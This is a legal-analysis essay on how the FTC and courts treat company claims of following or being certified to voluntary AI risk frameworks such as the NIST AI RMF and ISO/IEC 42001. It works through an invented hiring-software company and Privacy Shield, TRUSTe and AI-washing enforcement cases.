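# How Regulators and Courts Treat Claims of Conformity with Voluntary AI Risk Frameworks

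## Voluntary AI frameworks and the kinds of claim made about them

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence often tell customers and investors that they manage its risks according to a published framework, usually the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) or ISO/IEC 42001. The AI RMF comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that writes technical guidance and has no regulatory powers. ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Both documents date from 2023 and are voluntary frameworks, meaning guidance or standards that no law requires a company to adopt. A conformity claim is a public or contractual statement that a company, system or process follows, aligns with or is certified to such a framework.

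In most places, the law doesn't require a company to follow a voluntary framework or to claim that it does. Such a claim can still have legal consequences, because plenty of law concerns what people choose to say. A landlord has no duty to advertise a night porter, but a tenant who rents the flat because of the advertisement and finds no porter has grounds for complaint. A software company that announces on its website that it follows the NIST framework is in much the same position. In some places, a true claim also gives the company a legal advantage when things go wrong.

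How far the comparison holds depends on whether anyone can check the claim. A porter is either there or not. Whether a company "follows" the AI RMF is much harder to establish, for reasons that go back to how NIST wrote it. Whether a company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is easy to establish, but the certificate often covers less than a reader would assume. (Two neighbouring kinds of document raise questions of their own: harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and cites in the EU's Official Journal, and the safety frameworks that developers of the most capable models write for themselves.)

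### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce the framework. The agency gathered views through a request for information, three workshops and two public drafts, and released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) aims to provide a "catalog of outcomes and approaches" that organisations of any size in any sector can use.

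In the first half of the document, NIST names and describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The system does its intended job accurately and consistently ("valid and reliable", in NIST's terms); it is safe; it resists attack and recovers from failure; someone is accountable for it, and information about it is available to the people it affects; people can explain how it works and interpret its output; it protects privacy; and it is fair, with its makers keeping harmful bias in check. NIST does not expect every system to excel at all seven. It warns that the characteristics can conflict (a technique that protects privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse), that all seven rarely apply in every setting, and that people must use judgement in choosing metrics and thresholds.

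The second half is the Core, which is what companies usually mean when they say they use the framework. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions, each function into categories, and each category into numbered subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles, training and accountability for AI risk | 6 | 19 |
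| Map | Establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks, and does it | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

Each subcategory describes an outcome the organisation should achieve. For software that ranks job applicants, for example, the company records the intended use, the likely users and the laws that apply (Map 1.1), and estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm (Map 5.1). It evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results (Measure 2.11). It then plans a response to the risks it ranked as high priority (Manage 1.3) and gives someone the means and the responsibility to switch the system off if it does not behave as intended (Manage 2.4). The Govern subcategories, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6), apply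 throughout.

These outcomes are less demanding than they sound. A company satisfies the wording of Measure 2.11 once it has evaluated bias and recorded the results, whatever they are. The responses that NIST lists under Manage 1.3 include accepting the risk. Measure 2.6 calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, but under Map 1.5 the organisation sets that tolerance itself, and NIST says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". So a company could discover that its software marks down older applicants, document the finding, accept the risk and still match the text of those subcategories. It might well be breaking discrimination law, and a critic could cite Govern 1.1, under which it should understand and manage its legal obligations. The closest the framework comes to a prohibition is probably NIST's statement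 that development and deployment should stop where the risk is unacceptable, for instance where severe harm is already occurring.

A company also does not have to adopt all 72 subcategories. NIST writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", that some organisations may choose among the categories and subcategories while others apply them all, and that users may perform the functions in any order once a governance structure exists. NIST also publishes the Playbook, a companion set of practical suggestions, and invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of these as suit them.

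Organisations can tailor NIST's framework with a profile, a version of the Core worked out for one setting, such as hiring, which is one of NIST's own examples. An organisation can write a current profile of what it does now and a target profile of what it wants to do, then compare them to find the gaps. NIST has published one large profile itself, the Generative AI Profile. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, it came out on 26 July 2024, and a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure, followed in April 2026. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the generative profile as covering twelve risk areas that generative AI creates or makes worse, with more than two hundred suggested actions tied to the four functions.

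*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, builds on the AI RMF but names nine high-priority steps as the minimum expected of anyone who uses the profile. These include setting risk-tolerance thresholds and using red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). A company's claim to follow the Berkeley profile is therefore fairly easy to check, whereas NIST has set no such minimum for its own framework.

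NIST is also revising version 1.0, according to a notice its website has carried during 2026. According to the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Govern 3 covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and Measure 2.12 concerns environmental impact, so the count of 72 subcategories may change. The framework's name may change too, because NIST (2026) now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", at least in a November draft on attacks against such systems. NIST numbers its versions so that readers can tell major revisions from minor ones, but companies seldom have a reason to put the number on a website. Once a second version exists, the claim "we follow the NIST AI RMF" will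 not show which version a company means.

Nobody can hold an official certificate for any version of the AI RMF. Dhiman lists it as voluntary guidance without certification. NIST's plainest statement about certification concerns its Cybersecurity Framework. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, NIST says that it does not certify or endorse products or implementations and has no plans for a programme to assess conformity. The text of the AI RMF is as much an obstacle to certification as agency policy, because an auditor needs requirements that a company can fail, while the AI RMF lists outcomes that a company chooses from and lets it set its own risk tolerances.

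Private bodies now offer their own certification. The RAI Institute, for example, runs a certification programme that it describes as aligned with the AI RMF. Its certificate records the institute's opinion under its own scheme. A company that cited the certificate to call itself "NIST-certified" would be making a false claim, however good its practices were.

Even a company that did everything in the Core could not point to proof that this made its systems safer. NIST promised in 2023 to work on evaluating the framework's effectiveness, and its roadmap still lists this as work to be done.

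### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard in the same family as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Like them, it has seven clauses of requirements that take an organisation through planning, doing, checking and correcting. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, assess the impact of its systems on people, audit itself, have senior management review the results and fix what has gone wrong. These requirements are written with "shall", and an auditor can find each one met or unmet, whereas the AI RMF has no equivalent requirements.

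The standard nonetheless leaves the company two large choices. The first is scope, meaning which parts of the organisation the management system covers. The company records this scope, which can be the whole firm, one division or one product line. The certificate applies only within that scope and states it, often in a single sentence that readers of marketing copy almost never see.

The company also chooses its controls. Dhiman counts thirty-eight in the standard's Annex A, grouped under nine objectives, and a company does not have to adopt them all. It assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, checks its list against Annex A for anything it has overlooked, and records the outcome in a "statement of applicability" with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. It may add controls of its own. The AI RMF also allows selection, but under the standard the company must justify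 its omissions in writing, and an outsider reads the justification.

That outsider is a certification body, as ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems and splits the initial audit into two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents, examine the proposed scope and judge whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2 they interview staff, check records and follow a sample of decisions through the system to see whether people do what the documents describe. They record any unmet requirement as a nonconformity, and the organisation must correct major ones before it can have the certificate. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant it.

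Certificates typically run for three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and carry out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. A company can lose its certificate within the three years, so a claim on its website that was true when published may later become false.

Certification is an outside body's finding that an organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is a check on that outside body, usually by a national accreditor such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States or the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. For bodies that certify AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules, such as what auditors must know about the technology. Accreditation matters because a consultancy without it can still issue an "ISO/IEC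 42001 certificate" that looks the same to a customer as one from an accredited body.

Even an accredited certificate with a broad scope covers the organisation, not the model. According to Dhiman, the standard governs an organisation's processes, while the definition of unacceptable risk comes from context, contract or law. Auditors check whether the company has a procedure for testing its systems for bias and whether it follows that procedure, but they do not run the tests themselves. A company can follow an exemplary procedure and still decide to release a mediocre system.

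The certificate has value as evidence that outside auditors have examined the records and will do so again next year, which no claim about the AI RMF can show. Certification bodies know that readers easily read too much into it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to bind clients by contract not to imply that a management-system certificate covers a product or applies to activities outside its scope.

### Five grades of claim

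Companies choose their verbs with some care, and the usual ones can be roughly ordered by how much the company asserts. A stronger claim does not necessarily mean better conduct. A careful firm that says only "informed by" may run its systems better than a rival with a narrow certificate.

| Wording | What the company asserts | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| "Informed by" | The framework had some influence on what we do | Nobody who shaped the company's practices used it |
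| "Aligned with" | Our practices match the framework in substance | The practices contradict it, or nobody ever compared the two |
| "Follows" | We carry the framework out | The company leaves undone parts that it accepts apply to it |
| Self-declared conformity | We checked ourselves against every requirement and met each one | One applicable requirement is unmet, or no check took place |
| Accredited certification | An accredited outside body found that we meet the standard, within a stated scope | The certificate is missing, lapsed or unaccredited, or the activity falls outside its scope |

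Only self-declaration and certification have technical definitions, which ISO gives in ISO/IEC 17000, its vocabulary for conformity assessment. The other three terms are ordinary English, and their meaning depends on how a reader would understand them.

A claim that a company's practices are "informed by" a framework is nearly impossible to refute, because it describes what the company consulted rather than what it does. A single meeting where someone presented the framework's four functions might be enough to support it. To prove the claim false, a critic would need something like an email showing that the marketing department made it up on its own.

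"Aligned with" is a stronger claim, though it is hard to say how much stronger. Companies often support it with a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. Dhiman argues that such crosswalks obscure real differences between the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. A crosswalk also doesn't show whether the company does what either document describes. A single missing subcategory probably does not make "aligned" false, since readers expect a rough match. But a company that keeps no inventory of its AI systems and tests none of them before release is not aligned with the AI RMF on any reading.

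The word "follows" causes most of the difficulty. It could mean that the company has implemented all 72 subcategories, that it has chosen the ones relevant to its business, with reasons, and implemented those, or only that it works through the four functions in a continuing cycle. NIST's text supports the two looser readings, but a customer who has never opened the framework will probably understand something closer to the strict one. A company that made one assessment in 2023 and has done nothing since is not following the framework under any of these readings, because NIST says users should manage risk in a way that is "continuous, timely, and performed throughout the AI system lifecycle".

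Self-declared conformity suits ISO/IEC 42001 because the standard contains requirements that a company can test itself against before publishing the result. With the AI RMF, the company must first decide whether it is declaring conformity to all 72 subcategories or to a target profile it wrote for itself, and the declaration means little unless it names the target. A claim of conformity is easier to disprove than a claim that the company "follows" a framework, because one unmet requirement that applies to the company makes it false.

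Accredited certification is the easiest claim to check, because an outsider can ask for the certificate and read the issuing body, dates, accreditation mark and scope. So false claims of certification are seldom outright inventions, and probably more often exaggerate what a real certificate shows.

### An invented company

A single example makes it easier to compare one legal rule with another. Tarnbrook is an invented company that sells CV-screening software. Employers upload applications, and the software scores and ranks the applicants. Tarnbrook has shares on a US stock exchange, sells to private employers and public bodies in the United States, and has customers in the European Union. Its website carries three statements:

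- (A) "Our governance is informed by the NIST AI RMF."
- (B) "We follow the NIST AI RMF."
- (C) "We are certified to ISO/IEC 42001."

Statement A is true but gives an employer very little information. Tarnbrook's head of compliance read the framework and took the headings of the company's AI policy from the framework's four functions.

The internal assessment behind statement B went through the AI RMF line by line and found 40 of the 72 subcategories implemented, or about 56%. NIST says that the framework is not a checklist and that organisations may select from it, which would be a good defence if Tarnbrook had reviewed the other 32, decided that they did not suit its business and recorded why. Instead, the assessment marks them "not yet implemented" and assigns staff to work on them. One of them is Measure 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias, which is important for a seller of hiring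 software. In NIST's terms, Tarnbrook has a gap between its current profile and its target profile, and its website describes the target. The freedom to select does not help Tarnbrook, because it chose to implement all 72 subcategories and has finished 40.

Statement C rests on a genuine, current certificate from an accredited body. The certificate covers only Tarnbrook's hosting unit, which runs the servers. It does not cover the engineers who train and test the ranking model or the staff who handle employers' complaints. The statement is arguably true, since the hosting unit is part of Tarnbrook, but a personnel manager choosing hiring software will take "we" to mean the people who make it. "Our hosting operations are certified to ISO/IEC 42001" would have been accurate but less persuasive to buyers. Tarnbrook could also fix the statement by widening the certificate's scope to the whole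 company, though the certificate would still not show that the rankings are fair.

Regulators may treat these three statements as deceptive practices, investors may sue over them as securities fraud, and a public customer may have paid on a false claim. The statements can also help the company, as evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case, as a statutory defence in some American states, or through the presumption of conformity in European law. Newer statutes hold developers of the most capable models to safety frameworks that the developers wrote themselves.

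## When a false claim of conformity is a deceptive practice

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," has the widest reach of the rules that apply to Tarnbrook's website. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces it and only has to show that a company said something misleading about a framework, even a voluntary one.

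### The elements of deception

In a letter to a House committee, the FTC (1983) distilled its past cases into a test that the agency and federal courts still use. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the customer buys or does.

A representation can be express or implied. "We are certified to ISO/IEC 42001" is an express claim because it states its meaning directly. An implied claim is a message that customers take from a statement that doesn't spell it out. To identify implied claims, the FTC considers the whole document, which phrases appear next to each other, and the kind of product on sale. If the text does not settle the matter, it turns to surveys or expert witnesses. For example, a Listerine label said that the mouthwash killed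 germs by the million and then immediately mentioned colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the maker had implied a cure for colds.

Saying too little can also deceive. If a true statement gives customers a false belief, the company has to add whatever would correct it.

The FTC judges a statement by how a reasonable customer would understand it, which protects companies from liability for silly readings. In the FTC's stock example, a baker is not liable for the mistake of someone who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But the protection is limited, because an interpretation can be reasonable even if most customers do not share it. If a statement has two reasonable meanings, one true and one false, the seller is liable for the false one. If the seller targets a particular group, the FTC judges the statement as an ordinary member of that group would, so it reads a drug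 advertisement aimed at doctors with a doctor's knowledge.

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that businesses do not advertise things they think nobody cares about. It also presumes a claim is material if the seller knew or should have known it was false. Claims about safety or a product's central purpose usually count as material too. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

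None of the elements concerns the company's state of mind, so an honest mistake by a marketing department can be a deceptive practice. Proof that a seller meant to convey a false message does make the FTC's case easier. The FTC also need not find a customer who believed the claim or lost money because of it, since likely deception is enough. The agency treats materiality and injury as "different names for the same concept," because customers who would probably have chosen differently without the false claim were probably harmed.

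State law is mostly similar. Every state has its own statute against deceptive trade practices, and many legislatures have told their courts to look to the FTC's interpretations. The biggest difference is who can sue. Customers cannot sue under Section 5, but most state statutes allow private suits, usually by someone who can show a loss caused by the deception. Some statutes, such as California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, allow suits only by people who buy for personal or household use, so Tarnbrook's customers, who are employers, could not use them. Massachusetts lets businesses sue as well.

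### Evidence before the claim

Companies must have evidence for a claim before they publish it. Under the FTC's substantiation policy (1984), anyone who makes an objective claim about a product implies that they have a reasonable basis for it, so a company that publishes without one breaks the law. If it later gathers evidence that the claim is true, the FTC will often decline to sue, but the original violation remains.

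The amount of evidence a company needs to support a claim depends on the kind of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of checking it, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. A company that mentions a particular kind of proof must have it, so one that advertises an "independently audited" AI programme needs an independent audit.

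Companies can write "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" without anybody comparing their practices with the framework. A court might find the phrase too vague to be an objective claim. If the claim is objective, the factors for judging whether it had a reasonable basis weigh against a company that skipped the comparison. Going through 72 subcategories takes some staff time, a small burden compared with the harm that badly governed hiring software can do. A company that never made the comparison would have no reasonable basis for the claim, even if its practices happened to match the framework closely.

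The FTC says that a self-regulatory group's endorsement will not automatically shield a company from prosecution. A private certificate like those the RAI Institute issues would therefore count as evidence in the company's favor, but its weight would depend on what the certifier examined.

### False claims about Privacy Shield

The FTC's closest precedents come from data protection. (Its cases over claims about AI products, such as what they can do, raise different questions.) European law restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries, so the US Department of Commerce and the European Commission negotiated the EU-US Privacy Shield, which took effect in 2016 and gave American companies a lawful way to receive such data. Companies that joined this voluntary framework certified to the Commerce Department each year that they met its principles, and they advertised their membership.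 The department kept a public list of them.

SecurTest sold background checks, a business similar to Tarnbrook's. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of SecurTest, Inc* (2019), the company applied to join the framework in September 2017 but did not finish the process. Its privacy policy nevertheless stated that it "complies with" the framework and "has certified" to the Commerce Department. From October 2017, a line at the bottom of its webpage disclosed that the application was pending, but the FTC still called the privacy policy false or misleading. After FTC staff contacted it, SecurTest removed the statements by July 2018 and obtained its certification that August, but the agency went ahead with the case. The webpage notice did not correct the false statement in the policy, and the later certification did not make the earlier claim true.

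ReadyTech, a training company, worded its claim more carefully, stating that it was "in the process of certifying" its compliance. In *In the Matter of ReadyTech Corporation*, the FTC alleged that the company had started an application in October 2016 but had not completed the necessary steps and was no longer actively pursuing certification. The law firm ZwillGen pointed out in *Privacy Shield Applicants Shouldn't Misrepresent Certification Status, FTC Warns* (2018) that companies could still accurately describe the status of their applications. This is useful to any company partway through an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, provided it updates its statement if the audit stalls.

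EmpiriStat, which analyses clinical trial data, obtained a certification in February 2017 and let it lapse a year later. The Commerce Department warned it to take down its claims until it recertified, but EmpiriStat left them up. The FTC brought three counts in *In the Matter of EmpiriStat, Inc* (2020). The first alleged that EmpiriStat falsely claimed to be a current participant. Another alleged that it never promised the department to keep protecting data it had collected while in the programme, as departing members must.

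The remaining count is the most important for AI frameworks because it covered the year when the certificate was valid. Members had to verify each year that their published privacy practices were true and in place, and EmpiriStat could not produce a signed verification. The FTC treated EmpiriStat's statement that it "complies with" the framework as false because of this one unmet requirement. A company that declares its own conformity to ISO/IEC 42001 but has skipped the internal audit is in a similar position.

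### What the precedents are worth

All three companies settled by consent order without an admission. The settlements show what the FTC is prepared to allege, but no court ruled on the allegations.

One company, RagingWire, did fight for a while. It ran data centres where other businesses kept their servers. Its Privacy Shield certification lapsed in January 2018, and the Commerce Department warned it twice, but it left the claim online until October, after the FTC had contacted it. RagingWire argued that the FTC had not alleged that any customer cared about Privacy Shield. Wilson, writing for the Commission in *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss* (2020), rejected the argument because express claims are presumptively material and the FTC does not have to identify customers who relied on them. The Commission had applied the same presumption to Cambridge Analytica's Privacy Shield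 claims a few months earlier.

Wilson also gave a reason that does not depend on the presumption. RagingWire's customers risked heavy European fines if they sent data to the United States without a lawful mechanism, so they had good reason to care whether their data centre belonged to one. An AI vendor's customers rarely have such a direct legal stake in the vendor following the NIST framework, so this reason applies less well to them. The FTC would have to rely on the presumption or on evidence from the vendor's own sales material.

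The order decided only that the complaint was good enough to go to trial, and the commissioners who made that decision had also voted to issue the complaint. The case settled in June 2020 without a trial. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2020) defended the settlement in *Majority Statement* against their colleague Rohit Chopra, who wanted stronger terms. They reported that staff had found the company "touting its participation in Privacy Shield as a selling point", and they required it to obtain outside assessments for as long as it took part in the programme. They also counted 14 earlier Privacy Shield orders.

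The EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield on 16 July 2020, but the FTC still finalised its settlement with RagingWire, as Sheila Millar and Tracy Marshall note in *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Service Provider over Alleged Privacy Shield Misrepresentations*. A company therefore cannot count on the end of a framework to protect it from enforcement over its past claims. This could matter to anyone who claims to follow version 1.0 of the AI RMF after NIST has replaced it.

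The main weakness of these cases as precedents is that Privacy Shield had a list. Anyone could look up whether a company was on it. Claims to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate are nearly as easy to check. Claims to follow the AI RMF are not, because NIST keeps no list of users and has no procedure for joining. (European consumer law takes a simpler approach to membership claims and bans outright a false claim to have signed a code of conduct.)

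### The usual order

The orders in these cases use nearly identical language. ReadyTech, for instance, may not misrepresent its participation in any privacy or security programme sponsored by a government, a self-regulatory body or a standard-setting organisation. It also may not falsely claim to belong to, adhere to or comply with such a programme, or to be certified or endorsed by it.

The list of sponsors clearly covers NIST, a government agency, and ISO, a standard-setting organisation. The verbs cover most of what companies write about frameworks, though probably not "informed by". The words "privacy or security" are harder to apply. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate clearly falls within them because it concerns information security. The AI RMF deals with privacy and security among several other subjects, so a company under such an order could argue that the order does not cover a false claim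 about its bias testing. The FTC could bring a separate case under Section 5, but without the penalties for breaking an order.

Those penalties matter because a first offence carries none. In its letters to members of the public in *In the Matter of ReadyTech Corporation* (2018), the FTC told someone who wanted "large fines" that it had no authority to collect fines or civil penalties for violations of Section 5(a). ReadyTech would owe up to $41,484 per violation if it broke the order. Another correspondent asked whether the FTC would drop the case, since ReadyTech had removed the wording. The agency said no, because it wanted the threat of penalties in place in case the company made the claim again.

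Many companies get only a warning letter. When it announced the SecurTest settlement, the FTC disclosed that it had sent such letters to 13 companies that still claimed membership of Safe Harbor, Privacy Shield's defunct predecessor, and to two that falsely claimed certification under a set of Asia-Pacific privacy rules. The 13 companies had 30 days to remove the claims. A company with a false NIST claim on its website can thus expect its first encounter with the FTC to bring, at worst, legal fees, some embarrassment and a promise to comply. That may be enough to keep careful companies honest, but I doubt it deters the others much.

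### A seal provider that skipped its checks

The FTC can also bring a case against the certifier. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, and its published rules required every company with a seal to be recertified each year. In its 2015 case against the company, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc.*, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do the annual review more than 1,000 times from 2006 until January 2013.

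TRUSTe was a non-profit until July 2008 and had required its clients to say so in their privacy policies. After it became a for-profit company, it told clients about the change but kept recertifying some whose policies still called it a non-profit. The FTC charged it with giving those clients the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive the public. The statements in the FTC's *True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc., Doing Business as TRUSTe, Inc* (2014) show that the commissioners split over this count. Edith Ramirez, Julie Brill and Terrell McSweeny argued that TRUSTe had approved a statement it knew to be false and could have refused to recertify. Maureen Ohlhausen objected that the statement had been true when TRUSTe supplied it and that TRUSTe had never lied to its clients, so at most it had helped them mislead others.

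No commissioner objected to the count about skipped reviews. TRUSTe accepted an order barring it from misstating how or how often it checks companies. It also paid the Treasury $200,000 as disgorgement, which means giving up money made from the conduct.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certification body that promised annual surveillance audits and did not carry them out would be doing what TRUSTe did. A dispute like the one about the non-profit sentence could also arise if a certifier gave clients a badge reading "ISO/IEC 42001 certified", with no room to state the certification's scope, and renewed clients who used the badge to advertise products outside that scope. Under the majority's reasoning, the certifier may share liability for the deception. Under Ohlhausen's, its liability would depend on whether the badge was itself misleading when the certifier provided it.

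The FTC brought no charges against TRUSTe's clients in that case. A client that paid for a review without knowing it was never done would have an obvious moral excuse but a weak legal defense, because intent is not an element of deception.

### Whether anyone can comply with a NIST framework

Businesses often asked the FTC whether complying with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework would also satisfy the FTC's requirements. In 2016 the agency's staff answered that the framework is not a standard or checklist and has no specific requirements, so "there's really no such thing as 'complying with the Framework.'" The framework helps an organisation assess its security, set goals and plan improvements. The FTC instead judges whether a company's security is reasonable given the data it holds, its size and the cost of the available tools.

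The staff did think the two approaches fitted together well. They matched the framework's functions to past cases, including one against Twitter, which had allegedly given almost all its employees administrative control of its systems. But they were explaining how to avoid an *unreasonable* security programme, and did not discuss whether a claim to comply with the framework could deceive anyone. They also spoke for themselves, not for the commissioners. Their reasoning applies equally to the AI RMF, which has outcomes to choose from and no pass mark. It leads to two opposing arguments about claims to follow the AI RMF.

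The FTC judges a claim of conformity by what the customer understands it to mean. An employer who reads "we follow the NIST AI RMF" believes that the vendor has gone through the framework, does most of what applies to its business, and probably tests hiring software for bias. All of those beliefs can be false. A defence lawyer would argue that the claim itself cannot be false or misleading, because if there is no such thing as complying with the framework, there is no such thing as failing to comply. But that argument takes the claim's meaning from NIST rather than from the customer. FTC staff also wrote that companies should apply the cybersecurity framework "with a reasonable level of rigor", which would make little sense if every way of using it were equally good.

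I think some wordings mislead however well the company has implemented the framework, because they suggest that it passed a test. "NIST-compliant" sounds like the result of an inspection, and "meets NIST's requirements" refers to requirements that the AI RMF does not have. But if every wording were treated as misleading, a company that had conscientiously implemented all 72 subcategories would be deceiving its customers by saying that it follows the framework, and the law can't be meant to produce that result. Because the suggestion of a test is an implied claim, the FTC might also need a survey to show that buyers understand the wording that way, and it could not simply presume that every such claim is material.

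The better view is that a claim to follow the AI RMF is a loosely worded factual claim about the company's conduct. It is false when that conduct falls well short of what a reasonable customer would take the words to mean. Words such as "compliant" also suggest that the company has passed a test, and a company loses very little by avoiding them.

### Tarnbrook's three statements

Statement A, "Our governance is informed by the NIST AI RMF", would very probably survive. It is literally true, and Tarnbrook can substantiate it with its AI policy. The risk comes from what surrounds it. The FTC judges the impression that a page makes as a whole, and if Tarnbrook put the sentence under the heading "Tested for fairness", next to a NIST logo, employers might reasonably conclude that the framework had something to do with the testing. On a plain page the claim is weak enough that Tarnbrook could also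 argue that no employer would choose software because of it. (Vague praise that nobody takes seriously, known as puffery, is a separate defence and has mattered more in securities cases.)

Statement B, "We follow the NIST AI RMF", is at serious risk of being found deceptive. It is an express claim, so the FTC would presume it is material. Tarnbrook's own assessment marks 32 of the 72 subcategories "not yet implemented", including the one on bias. Tarnbrook's best defence is the loosest reading, that a company follows the framework if it keeps working through the four functions, as Tarnbrook arguably does. Some employers may well read it that way. But if a significant minority reasonably think Tarnbrook has done what the framework describes, Tarnbrook is liable for that meaning, and the sophistication of the other buyers is no defence.

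The internal assessment makes things worse for Tarnbrook, because the company now holds a document that contradicts its website. This seems to punish the company for checking, but the FTC would have a case either way, since without the assessment Tarnbrook would have lacked substantiation for its claim. Tarnbrook can also use the assessment to write a true statement, such as "We have implemented 40 of the 72 outcomes in the NIST AI RMF and are working on the rest." After ReadyTech, that statement would stay true only as long as the work continued.

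Statement C, "We are certified to ISO/IEC 42001", is the hardest of the three. Tarnbrook holds a current certificate from an accredited body, whereas SecurTest and EmpiriStat claimed a status they did not have. Tarnbrook's certificate covers only the hosting unit, so the FTC would have to argue that the statement implies it also covers the people who build and test the ranking software. A buyer of hiring software would very probably read "we" to include them.

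The FTC's 1983 letter gives reason to reject the defence that the scope is printed on Tarnbrook's certificate and any customer can ask for a copy. The letter cites the case of Litton Industries, which advertised the results of a survey of service technicians and disclosed only in the fine print that the survey was limited to agencies Litton had authorised. The Commission held that the fine print did not correct the misleading headline. Tarnbrook's disclosure is weaker than Litton's because it is not on the page.

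The FTC would still have to show that the difference matters to buyers, because it cannot always presume that an implied claim is material. It would look for sales emails in which Tarnbrook's staff used the certificate to answer questions about the ranking model. If it found any, I expect it would win. Otherwise the case would probably depend on a survey of personnel managers, and Tarnbrook would have a reasonable chance of winning.

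## Consumer-protection cases over claims about AI

The Privacy Shield cases concerned membership of a scheme. The FTC has also brought a run of cases over what companies say about AI itself, and these give the best indication of how it would handle a claim to follow an AI framework. It announced the first group in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. The target, as Fleischaker (2026) explains in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, is "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates or invents what its AI can do. The FTC relies on Section 5 for these cases, and state attorneys general rely on their own consumer-protection laws. (The Securities and Exchange Commission brings similar cases on behalf of investors.)

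The FTC filed 13 AI-washing cases from 2024 to May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). The table sorts six FTC cases and one Texas case by type of claim.

| Company | Kind of claim | What it told customers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies | Performance and safety | Its hospital software almost never makes a serious error | Settlement with Texas, no fine |
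| Evolv | Safety | Its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings | Settlement; some schools may cancel contracts |
| IntelliVision | Performance and fairness | Its face recognition has no racial or gender bias | Consent order |
| Workado | Performance | Its detector spots AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Consent order |
| CMG and two suppliers | Performance | Their AI aims advertisements using overheard conversations | Proposed orders, $930,000 in total |
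| FBA Machine | Earnings | Buyers of its AI-run online shops will earn a substantial income | Proposed settlement, $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Air AI | Earnings | Small businesses that buy in will earn a lot or get their money back | Proposed order, $18 million judgment |

The large sums all come from cases about earnings. FBA Machine's customers lost more than $15 million, according to the FTC's account in DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026). An employer's loss from believing that a software vendor follows a framework is much harder to quantify. Recovering money would also be harder. When the FTC alleges only a breach of the FTC Act, as it probably would over a false framework claim, it has to win an order in its own administrative proceeding and then sue in federal court for the money. DLA Piper makes this point about the CMG case, where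 the FTC avoided those steps because the companies agreed to pay.

### Claims that someone could measure

IntelliVision sold face-recognition software to manufacturers, which built it into products such as home security systems. The company promised "zero gender or racial bias" on its website and claimed in sales presentations that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market. It sent its algorithms to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST published the results.

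The FTC compared IntelliVision's claims with those results in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. The algorithms' error rates varied with a person's sex and region of birth, and in December 2023 at least 100 other algorithms were better at recognising that two pictures showed the same person. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision advertised training its software on millions of faces but had used pictures of about 100,000 people and variants of those pictures made with technology.

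The FTC called the accuracy and training claims false. Its bias count was worded more loosely, alleging that the bias claims were false or misleading, or that IntelliVision had no evidence for them when it made them. The agency therefore did not have to prove that the software was biased or settle what "bias" means. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports that the order became final in January 2025. The order bars the company from misrepresenting how well the software works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones.

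Tarnbrook has the same weakness. It has not evaluated its rankings for bias, so if one of its salespeople told an employer that the software was fair, the FTC could bring a case without examining the rankings.

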